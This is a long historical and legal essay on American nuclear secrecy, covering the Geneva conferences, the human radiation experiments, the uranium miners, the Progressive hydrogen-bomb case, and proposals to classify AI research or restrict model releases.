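The United Nations held its first conference on the peaceful uses of atomic energy in Geneva from 8 to 20 August 1955. By the IAEA's count, 38 governments submitted 1,067 papers and 1,428 participants attended, which made it the largest meeting yet held under the United Nations. The AEC reviewed about 11,000 documents for the conference. An October 1954 agreement with Britain and Canada had cleared much of what the Americans presented for release. The three countries had coordinated their declassification since 1947 because they had produced many of the secrets together.

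Willard Libby, an AEC commissioner, said in Time's *The Atomic Future*, "Now everybody feels he can talk freely." The Americans handed out an encyclopaedia of their results. According to a newspaper report, Papers Past's *Industrial Use of Atom*, the Soviet physicist Dmitri Blokhintsev described his country's first atomic power station, which had started up in 1954, and British experts predicted that atomic stations would power most of Britain within twenty years. That forecast proved far too optimistic.

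Two of the six sessions on reactor physics dealt with measured constants like those in the calculation above. American, Soviet, British and French physicists could now compare their figures. Any large disagreement would have meant a mistake by someone, because the chance that a neutron splits a uranium-235 nucleus is the same in every country. The Soviet Union had already built bombs and a power station, so its physicists must have had good working values. The AEC's policy had therefore kept such numbers mainly from students, companies and smaller countries. In August 1946, the senior scientists who reviewed documents for Groves had warned him that "the facts of nature cannot long be kept as classified information", and that trying to keep them secret for even a year or two would harm the country.

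Most of the constants were public by the second Geneva conference in September 1958, and Physics Today noted that reactor physicists spent only about half a session, out of eight and a half, on slow-neutron data.

### Fusion research

Physicists had also been trying to control fusion, the reaction that drives a hydrogen bomb, and use it to generate electricity. They heated hydrogen gas to enormous temperatures and tried to hold it in place with magnetic fields. Governments kept the work secret partly because a successful machine would release large numbers of neutrons, which could make plutonium. Igor Kurchatov, the scientific head of the Soviet bomb programme, broke the silence in 1956 with a lecture at Harwell, Britain's atomic research centre. American and British officials adopted a joint guide to declassification in January 1958, and on 30 August, just before the second Geneva conference,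 they announced the release of all their research on controlled fusion. (Quist's history misdates both the conference and the announcement to 1957.)

Scientists have shared their fusion results for nearly seventy years, but nobody has yet built a commercial fusion power station. This suggests that secrecy may not explain why nuclear power was slow to arrive.

### The price of openness

Reactors that generate electricity also make plutonium, and the chemistry used to recover useful fuel from spent rods can also extract bomb material. In 1957 the AEC declassified almost all the basic chemistry and practical technology of processing spent fuel, except for details specific to military and plutonium-production plants. By January 1960 it had released nearly everything about separating and handling plutonium. American officials knew that this could help other countries make weapons. One of them,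 Adrian Fisher, said in 1965 that the peaceful programme had made the extra cost of a bomb very low for any country with the technical ability.

India exploded a nuclear device in May 1974. Its plutonium came from a research reactor that Canada had supplied under a mid-1950s agreement and that used American heavy water. Indian engineers had separated the plutonium in their own plant, using a process the United States had made public. Quist concludes that some declassified information had helped the spread of weapons more than officials expected, and he counts the Indian test among the reasons for the alarm that followed. The AEC's lawyers had understood the law to mean that nobody could reclassify information after its release, so in 1981 Congress gave the Department of Energy a limited power to control the spread of some information that was no longer classified.

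Glenn Seaborg, the AEC's chairman, had defended the policy in 1965. He argued that other countries had their own uranium and scientists, and that if the United States refused to help them, they could turn to suppliers who asked for no firm promise of peaceful use. Britain and France support the first part of his argument, since both had built bombs without waiting for the American releases. But India got a reactor, heavy water and training as well as published papers, and its promises of peaceful use did not prevent the test. The physical supplies probably mattered more than the declassified reports, because a country with no spent fuel has little use for the chemistry of processing it. Much of the damage therefore came from giving up the monopoly on materials, which the United States and Canada could have kept without classifying any physics.

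### Secrecy or economics

TIME reported that the Joint Committee, in its first full survey of the peaceful uses of atomic energy, named government secrecy as the biggest handicap to progress. The legal ban on private ownership was a firmer obstacle, because until August 1954 no American company could have built its own power reactor, even if it had known how. The AEC could have built one sooner, and an experimental reactor in Idaho lit a few bulbs in December 1951. But the AEC had other priorities. Its *Ninth Semiannual Report to the Congress* listed its two main activities in 1950 as running its existing plants at full capacity and planning new ones.

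Government control did not prevent other countries from generating nuclear electricity. The Soviet station of 1954 and Britain's Calder Hall, which opened in 1956 and also made plutonium for weapons, belonged to governments at least as secretive as the American one. Britain was short of coal, while American power companies could buy it cheaply and had little reason to hurry into nuclear power.

Companies responded when the law changed. According to the Atomic Energy Commission, by June 1956 private and public organisations were prepared to spend $358 million on power reactors, compared with the $313 million the government planned to invest. Of the $358 million, $210 million was for reactors that the government would license but not help to finance. Some of these companies had probably been waiting for permission and information, but they also wanted protection against the cost of an accident,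 which commercial insurers would not fully cover. Congress limited their liability in 1957.

Secrecy may have done its most lasting damage to the supply of engineers. In 1956 the AEC considered the shortage of scientists and engineers a more serious obstacle than any lack of raw materials or money. Secrecy was only part of the cause, since every technical industry was short of them, but it had kept universities from teaching much of reactor design for almost a decade.

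The timing of later orders suggests that cost mattered more than secrecy. The Department of Energy says that all information on civilian nuclear power was public by 1959. The first American power company to order a large reactor simply because it expected the electricity to be cheaper than coal power did so in December 1963, for Oyster Creek in New Jersey. General Electric had offered the reactor at a fixed price and lost money on it.

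## Radiation experiments and fallout, and how they were concealed, 1945–2025

The AEC's secrecy also extended to medicine. It inherited from the Army a set of experiments in which doctors had injected hospital patients with plutonium, and within months it decided to keep them secret. Its officials wrote down their reasons, which had more to do with lawsuits and bad publicity than with bombs. Most of the evidence comes from the Advisory Committee on Human Radiation Experiments (ACHRE). According to *Building Public Trust*, the government's response to the committee's findings, President Bill Clinton set up ACHRE in January 1994 under the bioethicist Ruth Faden. The committee published its final report in October 1995.

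### The plutonium injections

By 1944 workers at Los Alamos were handling growing amounts of plutonium, and doctors could not tell how much had entered their bodies. That August Oppenheimer authorised research on detecting plutonium in the lungs and in excreta, but he preferred that other laboratories do any biological studies. Nine days later the Manhattan Project's doctors agreed to use both animals and people as research subjects, according to the Advisory Committee on Human Radiation Experiments (ACHRE).

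If a doctor injects a patient with a known amount of plutonium and collects the patient's urine, he learns what fraction leaves the body each day. He can then measure the plutonium in a worker's daily urine and divide by that fraction to estimate how much the worker has in his body.

Between April 1945 and July 1947 (the Nuclear Museum's dates), doctors in Oak Ridge, Rochester, Chicago and San Francisco injected eighteen patients with plutonium. They gave uranium to six others and polonium to five. None of these people could expect any medical benefit.

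Hospitals differed in what they told patients about the injections. At Oak Ridge, a doctor who claimed to have injected Ebb Cade, an apparently healthy man in his early fifties, said nobody had obtained Cade's consent. A Chicago investigator recalled telling patients that the substance "was not necessarily for the benefit of the patients but might help other people". ACHRE called this misleading because it suggested that the patients themselves might benefit. At the University of California, according to a second-hand account, doctors compared the new substance to others that had controlled growth in patients. The Rochester patients who received plutonium or uranium apparently knew nothing. Those who received polonium there may have known something, since they reportedly volunteered after hearing about "the general problem".

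The doctors did not expect the plutonium to make anyone ill at once, but they recognized that it could cause cancer ten or twenty years later. The Chicago team used the highest doses and chose only dying patients. Other teams chose less carefully, and a few Rochester patients were still alive more than twenty years later. ACHRE could not establish whether the plutonium had harmed anyone. The Rochester uranium experiment was riskier because the doctors were trying to find the dose that caused the slightest detectable injury. They reportedly reached that dose with the sixth patient.

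ACHRE judged the injections unethical, with the possible exception of the polonium injections. It accepted that the doctors wanted to protect workers and that the nuclear industry still benefits from the plutonium results. But it saw no need for deception, because people had written to the AEC to volunteer for radiation research.

### The 1947 memorandum

In December 1946 Hymer Friedell, who had been the Manhattan Project's deputy medical director, recommended releasing a report on two of the plutonium patients. He found nothing in it that the declassification guide protected. In February 1947 an AEC declassification officer disagreed. The officer thought the patients had probably consented, but the report did not mention consent. Without the right documents, the government risked "a devastating lawsuit", according to a formerly secret file that ACHRE found.

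On 17 April Colonel O. G. Haywood of the AEC turned this worry into a general rule. In a memorandum quoted in The Harvard Crimson's *Official Denied Existence of Gov't Radiation*, he asked the AEC not to release any document about human experiments that "might have adverse effect on public opinion or result in legal suits". He wanted officials to classify them as secret, according to Deseret News' *Fear of Suits, Bad Publicity Fueled Secrecy* (1994). By May reviewers were applying the rule even to routine health checks on plant workers.

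The AEC's insurance and public relations staff also reviewed medical papers, and were still doing so in April 1949. Deseret News' *Smoking Gun Targets Radiation Tests* (1994) describes a study of uranium exposure that scientific reviewers wanted to release. A public relations official objected that the study mentioned hospitalized workers and might affect certain lawsuits, and the AEC restricted it.

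At the same time, the AEC wrote strict rules for future experiments. Carroll Wilson, its general manager, wrote in April 1947 that experimental treatment must offer some prospect of helping the patient, and that two doctors must certify that the patient understood and agreed. In a November letter he called for "informed consent in writing". But few of the AEC's researchers seem to have received these letters. Officials also used the new rules to decide which reports on old experiments they could declassify. All seventeen of the earlier plutonium injections broke the rules, so the reports on them stayed secret.

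This secrecy had little to do with protecting weapons. During the war the Army had hidden even the name of plutonium, but the Smyth Report had since revealed it. In July 1947 two division directors at the AEC's Argonne laboratory thought that releasing the reports would not harm the national interest. Knowing how fast a patient in Chicago excreted plutonium would not have helped a Soviet engineer build a better bomb. ACHRE allows that some officials may have believed bad publicity would endanger the weapons programme and therefore the country, but that argument could justify hiding almost any mistake. In public, the AEC maintained that secrecy should be limited to matters of national security.

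In 1950 Wright Langham of Los Alamos and the Rochester doctors compiled the plutonium results. Their report became the basis for widespread safety procedures, but the public could not see it until 1971. When the AEC followed up the surviving patients in 1973, its officials falsely told one man's doctor that they were studying the effects of past medical treatment. They told the families of dead patients the same thing.

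### The release at Hanford

The AEC had a better reason for secrecy in December 1949, when it deliberately released radioactive gas at Hanford. The Soviet Union had just tested its first bomb, and the US Air Force wanted to estimate Soviet plutonium production by detecting the gases that escape from the chemical plants. In earlier trials, aircraft had lost track of Hanford's normal emissions within two miles, so the planners needed a stronger source.

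They got it by processing fresh, or "green", fuel, and the operation became known as the Green Run. The main hazard was iodine-131, a radioactive isotope that collects in the thyroid gland and loses half its activity every eight days. Hanford usually let spent fuel cool for at least 90 days before dissolving it. This time the operators waited only 16 days, so the fuel contained about

2^((90 − 16)/8) ≈ 600

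times as much iodine-131 as usual. They also left off the scrubbers, which normally removed an estimated 90 per cent of the iodine from the exhaust.

*Nuclear Health and Safety* (1993), a report by the GAO, the investigative arm of Congress, puts the recorded release at about 7,800 curies of iodine, nearly twice the forecast. (A curie is 37 billion radioactive decays a second.) The weather was bad for the test, and the gas lingered near the ground for days. Contamination on plants reached 400 times the level that Hanford allowed permanently, and nobody warned the people living nearby. Two contractor officials later disagreed about whether their own side or the Air Force had decided to go ahead.

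The Green Run probably did little harm to public health. Hanford had released almost 685,000 curies of iodine in the rush to make plutonium between 1944 and 1947, more than eighty times as much as the Green Run. But the planners could not have known the risk was small, because nobody yet understood that children would absorb iodine mainly by drinking milk from cows on contaminated pasture. Herbert Parker, Hanford's manager, called the risk "negligible" but reported that his health staff would resist repeating the release.

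ACHRE accepted that the government needed to hide the purpose of the test, since the Soviet Union might otherwise have found ways to conceal its emissions. But it pointed out that a government can warn people about a hazard without revealing why it is creating one. With a warning, people near Hanford could have stayed indoors or changed what they ate. ACHRE could not say whether a warning would have revealed too much.

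Hanford kept other secrets for both security and public relations. In 1946 security agents took a biologist named Karl Herde to nearby farms and introduced him as Dr George Herd of the Department of Agriculture. He claimed to be testing an instrument for measuring the "health and vigor" of livestock, but he was measuring the iodine in their thyroids. In 1954 Parker warned that parts of the Columbia River might have to be closed to public fishing. Hanford did not warn the public about contaminated fish until many years later, partly because the figures could have revealed its plutonium output and partly because it feared the public's reaction.

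### The uranium miners

The uranium miners of the American West suffered much greater harm, and officials hardly needed to classify anything to keep them ignorant of the danger. In 1948 the AEC promised to buy all mined uranium ore at a guaranteed price, and several thousand men, many of them Navajo, went to work on the Colorado Plateau. Uranium ore gives off radon, a radioactive gas that builds up in unventilated tunnels.

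Researchers had reported in 1879 that miners in the Ore Mountains of central Europe were dying of lung cancer, and by 1932 Germany and Czechoslovakia were paying compensation for it. Sceptics objected that the radiation dose from radon seemed too low to be the cause. In 1951 William Bale and John Harley showed that radon's decay products cling to dust and stay in the lungs. This raised the estimated dose 76-fold, enough to explain the cancers.

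The AEC already required companies that processed beryllium, a toxic metal used in bombs, to keep workers' exposure within its limits. Merril Eisenbud, a health specialist in its New York office, recommended similar terms for uranium contracts. AEC headquarters replied that the law gave it no authority over safety in the mines, and moved uranium buying from New York to Washington. ACHRE thought publicity explained the difference. Beryllium had quickly killed workers and people living near an Ohio plant, and newspapers had reported the deaths, whereas lung cancer in uranium miners would take more than a decade to appear.

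The Public Health Service began measuring radon in the mines in 1949. Duncan Holaday, who directed the study, found levels on the Navajo reservation "beyond all expectations". But the owners of private mines could refuse entry, so the service agreed orally not to alarm the miners by telling them of the danger. Holaday testified in 1983 that "you knew perfectly well you were not doing the correct thing". In 1952 the service announced that it had found no evidence of health damage from radioactivity, though few men had yet worked in the mines long enough to develop cancer. The same year Wilhelm Hueper, a government cancer researcher, cancelled a talk in Colorado after his director ordered him to omit the European deaths. Hueper said the order came at the AEC's request.

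At a closed AEC meeting in 1956, one official reported a tentative decision to "sit tight" and leave the problem to the states. Eisenbud answered that the AEC set the price of ore and should raise it if mine owners could not afford ventilation. The first federal warning to miners that ACHRE found was a 1959 pamphlet that mentioned lung cancer but not the size of the risk. The government did not set an enforceable radon standard for its suppliers until 1967. By 1990, lung cancer had killed 410 of the 4,100 miners in the study group, compared with about 75 expected deaths.

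In *Begay v. United States* (1984), a federal judge found that the miners' situation "cries for redress" but that the government was immune from their suit. He attributed the government's conduct largely to its urgent need for uranium. ACHRE found no record of any official citing national security as a reason not to ventilate the mines, and it considered ventilation relatively cheap. A Colorado mining official claimed in 1960 that a strict limit would force 98 per cent of the state's mines to suspend work. But radon levels in mines leased from the AEC fell dramatically within ten months of the first inspections in 1959, so any interruption could probably have been short.

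### Fallout from Nevada

The AEC began testing bombs in the open air in Nevada in 1951. The explosions were visible from Las Vegas, so the AEC could not hide them as it could the injections. It usually waited for winds that would carry the fallout away from the big cities to the south and west, and much of the fallout landed on ranches and small towns in Nevada and Utah. The AEC both ran the tests and judged their safety, and it assured residents that they were in no serious danger.

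In the spring of 1953 ranchers around Cedar City, Utah, lost more than 4,000 sheep that had grazed downwind. Some of the veterinarians who examined the animals suspected radiation, but the AEC announced the following January that radiation had played no part. The ranchers sued, and Judge A. Sherman Christensen ruled against them in 1956. After a congressional investigation uncovered new documents in 1979, they went back to him. In 1982 he found that government officials had committed a fraud on his court by withholding evidence and pressuring witnesses, and he ordered a new trial. An appeals court reversed him because it did not think the evidence proved fraud. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case, and the ranchers received no compensation.

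Iodine-131 from the Nevada tests reached people across most of the country, mainly through fresh milk. The National Cancer Institute published dose estimates in 1997, more than a decade after Congress asked for them. Its researchers later estimated that the iodine-131 would cause about 49,000 extra thyroid cancers, with a range from 11,300 to 212,000. The range is wide because they had to reconstruct doses from old fallout readings and milk consumption records, and because the cancer risk from a given dose of iodine-131 is uncertain. Nearly all of these cancers would occur in people who were under 20 during the tests. Thyroid cancer is usually treatable, so there would be far fewer deaths.

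### Bravo and the search for bones

On 1 March 1954 the United States exploded a hydrogen bomb called Bravo at Bikini in the Marshall Islands. Its yield of 15 megatons was about two and a half times what the designers expected. Fallout landed on the inhabited atolls of Rongelap and Utirik, and American forces moved the islanders away on 3 March, according to *A Reconstruction of Chronic Dose Equivalents for Rongelap and Utirik Residents*, by Lessard, Greenhouse and Miltenberger. Forecasters had told the commanders hours before the test that the winds were becoming less favourable, but the later *Medical Survey of Rongelap People* attributed the fallout on the atolls to an unpredicted shift in the winds.

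On 11 March the AEC announced that the evacuation was a precaution, that nobody had burns and that everyone was well. Many of the Rongelap people developed skin burns within days. Their young children received the highest thyroid doses, about three times those of adults. Scientists have since projected that all the tests there would cause about 170 extra cancers among Marshall Islanders.

The AEC lost control of what the public knew when a Japanese fishing boat, the *Lucky Dragon*, reached port on 14 March with 23 sick crewmen. Strauss suggested that the boat had been inside the danger zone the United States had announced, but it had been outside. The radio operator died in September. Japanese scientists analysed the ash from the deck and published their findings, which helped physicists abroad deduce how the bomb worked. The AEC had a real weapons secret to protect, but its reassurances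 about the islanders' health did nothing to keep that secret. It did not publish an account of how far dangerous fallout had spread until February 1955.

The tests also scattered strontium-90, which the body stores in bone because it behaves like calcium. The AEC's Project Sunshine set out to measure how much people around the world had absorbed, and its scientists especially wanted tissue samples from children. At a secret meeting in January 1955, Willard Libby complained of "great gaps" in the data and said that anyone who knew "how to do a good job of body snatching" would be serving the country. The newspaper report *In 1950's, U.S. Collected Human Tissue to Monitor Atomic Tests* (1995) says documents show that the commissioners knew the work was legally and ethically dubious.

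Researchers used a cover story to obtain the bones of stillborn infants, and told themselves that a partial truth was not a lie. ACHRE found that officials had openly discussed public relations as a reason for secrecy, but it had trouble finding a security reason in the records, and surviving participants could not easily supply one. The results were less secret than the way researchers had obtained the samples. The National Security Archive lists a February 1957 article, "Strontium-90 in Man", in which the geochemist J. Laurence Kulp and his colleagues reported their measurements.

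From 1958, scientists and volunteers in St Louis collected baby teeth for the same purpose, and parents sent in thousands. Asking parents for baby teeth is much easier than asking for a dead child's bones, but the survey showed that many families would help if researchers told them the truth.

### Research that was never secret

Much of the AEC's human research was public from the start. Its medical advisers reported in 1955 that less than 5 per cent of the medical programme was classified. ACHRE found very few cases after about 1950 in which the government had classified the existence of a human radiation experiment. Yet the AEC denied sponsoring human experiments while its Isotopes Division was advertising their success. The Harvard Crimson quotes Jonathan Moreno, who worked for ACHRE, on an official who made such a denial in 1950: "Either he was misinformed or he was simply covering up".

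Some open research was also unethical. At the Fernald School in Massachusetts, scientists fed boys cereal containing small amounts of radioactive material without telling their parents about the radiation, and published the results. In Alabama, the Public Health Service withheld treatment from Black men with syphilis for forty years while its doctors reported on the study in medical journals. ACHRE acknowledged that doctors in the 1940s often experimented on patients without their knowledge. Secrecy therefore does not explain why the doctors who injected patients with plutonium failed to ask for consent, but for about thirty years it kept those patients from finding out and suing.

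### How the records came out

Neither publication in technical journals nor the first official disclosures did much to inform the public. In October 1986 the House Subcommittee on Energy Conservation and Power released a staff report, *American Nuclear Guinea Pigs*, which described 31 experiments on about 695 people, including the eighteen plutonium patients. It attracted little lasting attention. According to the physicians' organisation IPPNW (2023), Representative Edward Markey and other critics thought the findings threatened President Reagan's nuclear build-up.

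Residents near Hanford had more success. In February 1986 the Department of Energy answered activists' requests with 19,000 pages of old documents, and reporters and citizens found references to the Green Run in them. Senator John Glenn then asked the GAO to look for similar releases, and it found twelve more. According to ACHRE, government searches had raised the total to several hundred by 1995. Nearly 250 of these releases were explosions at Los Alamos that tested the implosion method with a radioactive source.

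In November 1993 the reporter Eileen Welsome published in the *Albuquerque Tribune* the names and life stories of several patients injected with plutonium, who had previously been identified by code numbers. Hazel O'Leary, the energy secretary, had already begun reviewing her department's secrets, and that December she promised to open its records on human experiments. Clinton created the Advisory Committee on Human Radiation Experiments (ACHRE) a month later.

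AIP's *Panel Releases Report on Human Radiation Experiments* (1995) quotes ACHRE's conclusion that the physical harm from the radiation was probably less than the damage caused by secrecy and later dishonesty. This is plausible for the plutonium injections and the Green Run, but it poorly describes what happened to the uranium miners, hundreds of whom died.

### Compensation

ACHRE recommended an apology and payment for people subjected to experiments that the government had hidden to avoid embarrassment or lawsuits, according to the Los Angeles Times (1995). Clinton apologised when he received the report. In 1996 the government agreed to pay $4.8 million to settle claims over twelve of the injection patients.

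Congress had already passed the Radiation Exposure Compensation Act in 1990, after the courts had rejected claims from miners and people living downwind of the Nevada tests. The act offered $100,000 to uranium miners, $75,000 to people who had taken part in tests on site and $50,000 to downwinders with certain cancers. Miners with lung cancer had to prove a radon exposure of 200 to 500 working level months, a unit that combines the concentration in the air with the time spent breathing it. ACHRE objected that the act required miners to show a much higher risk than downwinders, asked for documents that many Navajo families did not have, and set a stricter test for smokers without good scientific grounds. ACHRE proposed requiring only a minimum period of work underground. In 2000 Congress lowered the threshold to 40 working level months and extended eligibility to workers who had milled or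 transported the ore.

The law lapsed in June 2024, when Congress failed to agree on an extension. By then the government had paid about $2.6 billion on more than 41,000 claims. Congress revived the programme in July 2025, raised the payment for downwinders to $100,000 and gave new claimants until the end of 2027 to apply. It also extended eligibility to New Mexicans who had lived downwind of the first atomic test, eighty years earlier, and to people with certain illnesses who had lived near Manhattan Project waste in Missouri, Tennessee, Kentucky and Alaska.

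## The born-secret rule in court and its reach to private research, 1979–2026

The AEC had relied on requests and threats when private authors wrote about the bomb. The Pennsylvania physicists cut their chapter and *Scientific American* cut Bethe's article, and no judge ruled on whether the government could have forced them to. In March 1979 the government asked a court to apply the born-secret rule to a magazine. It won, but the case ended before a higher court decided whether the rule was constitutional.

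### The article and the lawsuit

Howard Morland, a freelance writer on energy and nuclear weapons, wrote an article for *The Progressive*, a monthly magazine in Madison, Wisconsin, on how a hydrogen bomb works. He had worked this out from unclassified sources, and he wanted ordinary citizens to be able to form their own opinions about nuclear weapons. On 27 February 1979 the managing editor sent the article to the Department of Energy, which had inherited the AEC's weapons work, and asked it to check the technical details. Two officials concluded that a significant part of the article was Restricted Data.

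The department offered to help rewrite that part. On 7 March the magazine's lawyer replied that it would publish the article unless the government promptly got a court order. The government sued the next day, and on 9 March Judge Robert Warren temporarily forbade publication. Government orders that stop speech before it is published are called prior restraints, and American courts presume them unconstitutional.

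In *United States v. Progressive, Inc.* (Warren 1979), the government argued that publication would do immediate and irreparable harm by helping more countries acquire hydrogen bombs. It also relied on the Atomic Energy Act of 1954, which forbids anyone to disclose Restricted Data with reason to believe that this will injure the United States or help a foreign nation.

The magazine replied that any diligent reader could find the same information, that the harm was conjecture, and that the country was not at war. The government conceded that some of the material was public but said the article's core had never appeared in print. It also claimed that it could censor facts from public sources if an author had combined them into something dangerous enough.

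According to EBSCO, a publisher of reference works, the expert witnesses agreed that Morland's information was accurate but disagreed about the danger. Hans Bethe testified for the government that the design was not in the public literature and that he did not believe outside scientists knew it. Theodore Postol, an expert for the magazine, used Bethe's writing on the hydrogen bomb as one of his sources.

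### Warren's reasoning

Warren heard the case on 26 March. He accepted that prior restraint is almost always unconstitutional, but the Supreme Court had suggested in 1931 that a government could stop a newspaper from printing troop movements in wartime. He thought the technical parts of Morland's article were comparable, because a nuclear war could begin without warning.

He also explained why he was not following the Pentagon Papers case of 1971, in which the Supreme Court had refused to stop newspapers from publishing a secret history of the Vietnam War. Those documents described events at least three years old, he wrote, and the government had shown little danger beyond embarrassment. In the case before him, Congress had also passed a specific law against disclosing Restricted Data.

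Warren thought the article might help a medium-sized country avoid "blind alleys" in developing a hydrogen bomb, though the country would still need a large industry and gifted scientists. He cited French physicists who, in the late 1930s, had left part of the chain reaction out of their equations. The missing idea now seems elementary, but no one noticed the omission for about a year. He also saw no reason why voters needed the technical details to debate nuclear policy.

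The judge decided the case on the "disparity of risk". If he wrongly stopped the magazine from publishing, someone could correct the mistake later, but he feared that wrongly letting it publish could lead to nuclear annihilation.

This argument compares the worst outcomes without accounting for how likely they are. By Warren's own account, the article might speed up some country's programme, and many other things would have to go wrong before anyone died. He said he was applying a test from two of the justices in the Pentagon Papers case, which requires direct and immediate harm. He found that the government had met it, but he did not explain how possibly saving an unnamed country some time amounted to immediate harm. His reasoning would allow a judge to ban almost any publication about a sufficiently terrible weapon.

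Warren was reluctant to issue a preliminary injunction, which would ban publication until a final judgment. The Federation of American Scientists had urged both sides to settle and warned that similar conflicts could arise over other technologies, such as recombinant DNA. Warren offered the two sides a panel of five mediators: two weapons scientists, two people from the media, and a lawyer or retired judge as chairman. The offer failed, and he issued the injunction.

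### How the secret came out

The injunction also restricted what the magazine's staff could say. In June its editor, Erwin Knoll, told a radio audience that he could not discuss the article's contents or confirm or deny anything others had published (MPR, 1979). He found it hard even to explain what the case was about. Meanwhile, the *Milwaukee Sentinel* had sent a reporter to public libraries in Wisconsin and Illinois.

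In September, while the magazine's appeal was pending, the *Press Connection*, another Madison paper, printed a letter containing much of the same information. Mark and Scher recount that the government then dropped the case. The appeal became moot because there was no longer a secret to protect, and *The Progressive* published Morland's article that autumn. The injunction had delayed the article by about six months, and any foreign government following the case could tell from it that Morland was roughly right.

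### Why the rule remains undecided

The born-secret rule is still law, and the Supreme Court has never considered whether it violates the First Amendment's protection of speech and the press. Warren was a trial judge, so his opinion does not bind other courts. He found that the Act applied to the magazine and was neither too vague nor too broad, but added that the danger would have justified an injunction even without the Act. Because he believed the article contained ideas that were not public, he did not have to decide whether the government could ban a work made up entirely of published facts.

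Later cases have offered few chances to settle these questions. Mark and Scher explain that a prosecutor who takes a leak to trial may have to reveal more secrets to prove the charge, so officials often prefer to discipline people quietly. When they do prosecute, they tend to use the Espionage Act. Ben-Ami Kadish, arrested in 2008, had passed about 150 documents to Israel, including Restricted Data on nuclear weapons, but prosecutors charged him with espionage. Such defendants have usually had official access to the secrets anyway, so their cases would not test how the rule applies to someone like Morland.

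### A private laser process

The rule also applies to commercial inventions. Silex Systems, an Australian company, developed a way to enrich uranium with lasers tuned to excite molecules containing uranium-235 and leave those containing uranium-238 largely unaffected. In 2001 the Department of Energy declared information about the process Restricted Data.

Under the born-secret rule, the process had been secret since somebody first wrote it down, so the department did not make it secret. Quist quotes a former classification officer as saying that the words "born classified" gave his profession "unanswerable authority".

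The laser process is unusual because it was a commercial technology and the government publicly announced its decision to classify it. People often describe it as the only privately developed technology classified in this way, but the government had treated other private information as secret. Officials had said that Morland's article contained classified information, and the AEC had tried to retrieve the Pennsylvania physicists' draft. People outside the government cannot rule out unannounced cases.

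Silex kept developing its process under the restrictions. A company that already guards its methods as trade secrets loses less from official secrecy than a magazine does, especially if it can still sell its product, so it has less reason to challenge the rule in court.

### The proposal to classify AI research

Some people now propose similar controls on AI research. Mark and Scher analyse two policies: letting the government classify research, and requiring developers to get approval before they train or release powerful models. They see the Atomic Energy Act as a precedent for classification because Congress used it to give an agency control over sensitive knowledge, including knowledge produced outside the government. They argue that an American agency would probably need a new law of that kind, because courts expect Congress to authorise such important policies clearly.

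They also suggest that atomic secrecy may have worked, since only nine countries have nuclear weapons and there are no widely known reports of terrorists having them. This is weak evidence that keeping knowledge secret worked, because a terrorist group that understood a bomb perfectly would still need fissile material, which is very hard to make or steal. Warren made a similar point when he described the industry that hydrogen bombs require.

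Mark and Scher expect courts to treat an order against publishing AI research as a classic prior restraint. The First Amendment protects academic research and probably commercial research too, though perhaps less strongly. To stop a journal from printing a paper, even one marked secret, the government would have to ask a judge for an order, as it did with the Pentagon Papers, and show that publication would cause direct, immediate and irreparable harm. In 1979 it could point to what hydrogen bombs had done in tests. Writing in September 2025, Mark and Scher saw no comparable demonstration of AI's destructive power, and doubted that a speculative danger would be enough, even one to human survival.

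Mark and Scher think limits on releasing models would be easier to defend, partly because people do not use a model's weights to discuss ideas. The weights are the numbers, often billions or trillions of them, that determine how the model responds. In a case about an encryption program called Snuffle, a federal appeals court distinguished between source code, which programmers read, and object code, which only instructs a machine. Mark and Scher liken weights to object code and training algorithms to source code.

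A licensing system can also protect the developer. Courts have accepted licences that affect speech if the standards are clear, officials decide promptly, applicants can go to court, and the government has to justify a refusal. If a court considered the rules neutral about the content of a model's output, the government would need to show only that it had an important interest and that the rules were reasonably connected to it. Courts have often upheld restrictions on software on similar grounds.

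Safety tests mostly examine text, which leaves rules based on them open to a free-speech challenge. A rule against models that explain how to make biological weapons restricts content, so a court might require the government to have a compelling reason and to write the rule narrowly. Mark and Scher think the government could still win. In 2010 the Supreme Court let it bar a charity from training terrorist groups, even in peaceful conflict resolution, without proof that an attack was imminent.

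Their distinction between research and release is legally persuasive, but a limit on release may be hard to enforce. A developer can copy weights as easily as any other file, and Sherman (2026) points out in *Why AI models like Claude Fable and Mythos defy traditional export control frameworks* that export controls have worked far worse for software and data than for physical goods.

### An illustration: the 1946 definition rewritten for AI

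The following text is hypothetical and comes from no bill. It keeps the structure of the 1946 definition but replaces atomic weapons with advanced AI models, and fissile material with the chips used to train them:

*"Restricted AI Data" means all data concerning the training or use of advanced AI models, the production of chips for training them, or the use of such chips to provide AI services, except data that the responsible agency has decided it can publish without harming the national defence.*

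Read literally, it would apply to information held or produced by:

- engineers at AI companies, who would need clearances to read one another's results and might have no right to keep their own notes without them;
- university lecturers who teach students how to train large models, even from published textbooks, until the agency released the material;
- a student who discovers on a home computer how to train a model with a tenth less computing;
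- volunteers who write free training software, and the websites that host it;
- employees of chip factories and data centres who record output or performance;
- a journalist who estimates the size of a new model from building permits and electricity use; and
- anyone whose AI system suggests a better way to train AI systems.

If the agency copied the rest of the 1946 rules, people could produce the information but would risk prosecution for sharing it when they had reason to believe it would help a foreign country. People at foreign companies read AI papers, so a cautious researcher might stop publishing.

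In 1946 the definition mainly affected secret government laboratories, but AI companies and universities have produced most of the comparable knowledge about AI and published much of it. Under Mark and Scher's narrower proposal, agencies would classify only particular kinds of research. But the agencies might have to keep their list of forbidden methods secret, as Groves's staff did with their declassification guide.

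### AI systems that produce nuclear secrets

An AI system might also produce what existing law treats as Restricted Data, since Congress made no exception for machines. A model trained only on public text could combine scattered facts much as Morland did. Warren stressed that this took considerable skill, because an author has to recognise what is relevant and ask the right questions. A capable model could supply some of that skill to a user who lacked it.

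It is unclear who would be responsible. Mark and Scher expect courts to treat a model's output as the speech of the person using it, so a user who published that output would be in much the same position as Morland. The developer's position is harder to judge. Officials had warned *The Progressive* that its article contained secrets, but a company might not know that its model had revealed any, and staff without clearances could not check.

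In 2025 the AI company Anthropic and the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the branch of the Department of Energy responsible for nuclear weapons, addressed part of this problem. They developed a classifier, an automatic filter meant to distinguish dangerous questions about nuclear weapons from harmless ones about subjects such as power stations or medicine. It can flag a suspicious conversation without establishing whether the model's answers are correct. If officials told the company which answers were right, they would reveal the secrets, which is the difficulty Bradbury had identified in the Pennsylvania manuscript.

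Testing in government laboratories would partly avoid it, because cleared scientists could judge the answers themselves. On 27 July 2026, Representatives Sara Jacobs, a California Democrat, and Celeste Maloy, a Utah Republican, introduced a bill to require such tests. U.S. Congress' *AI Threat Output and Monitoring Incident Containment Act* (2026), or ATOMIC Act, would direct the NNSA to set up a seven-year evaluation programme.

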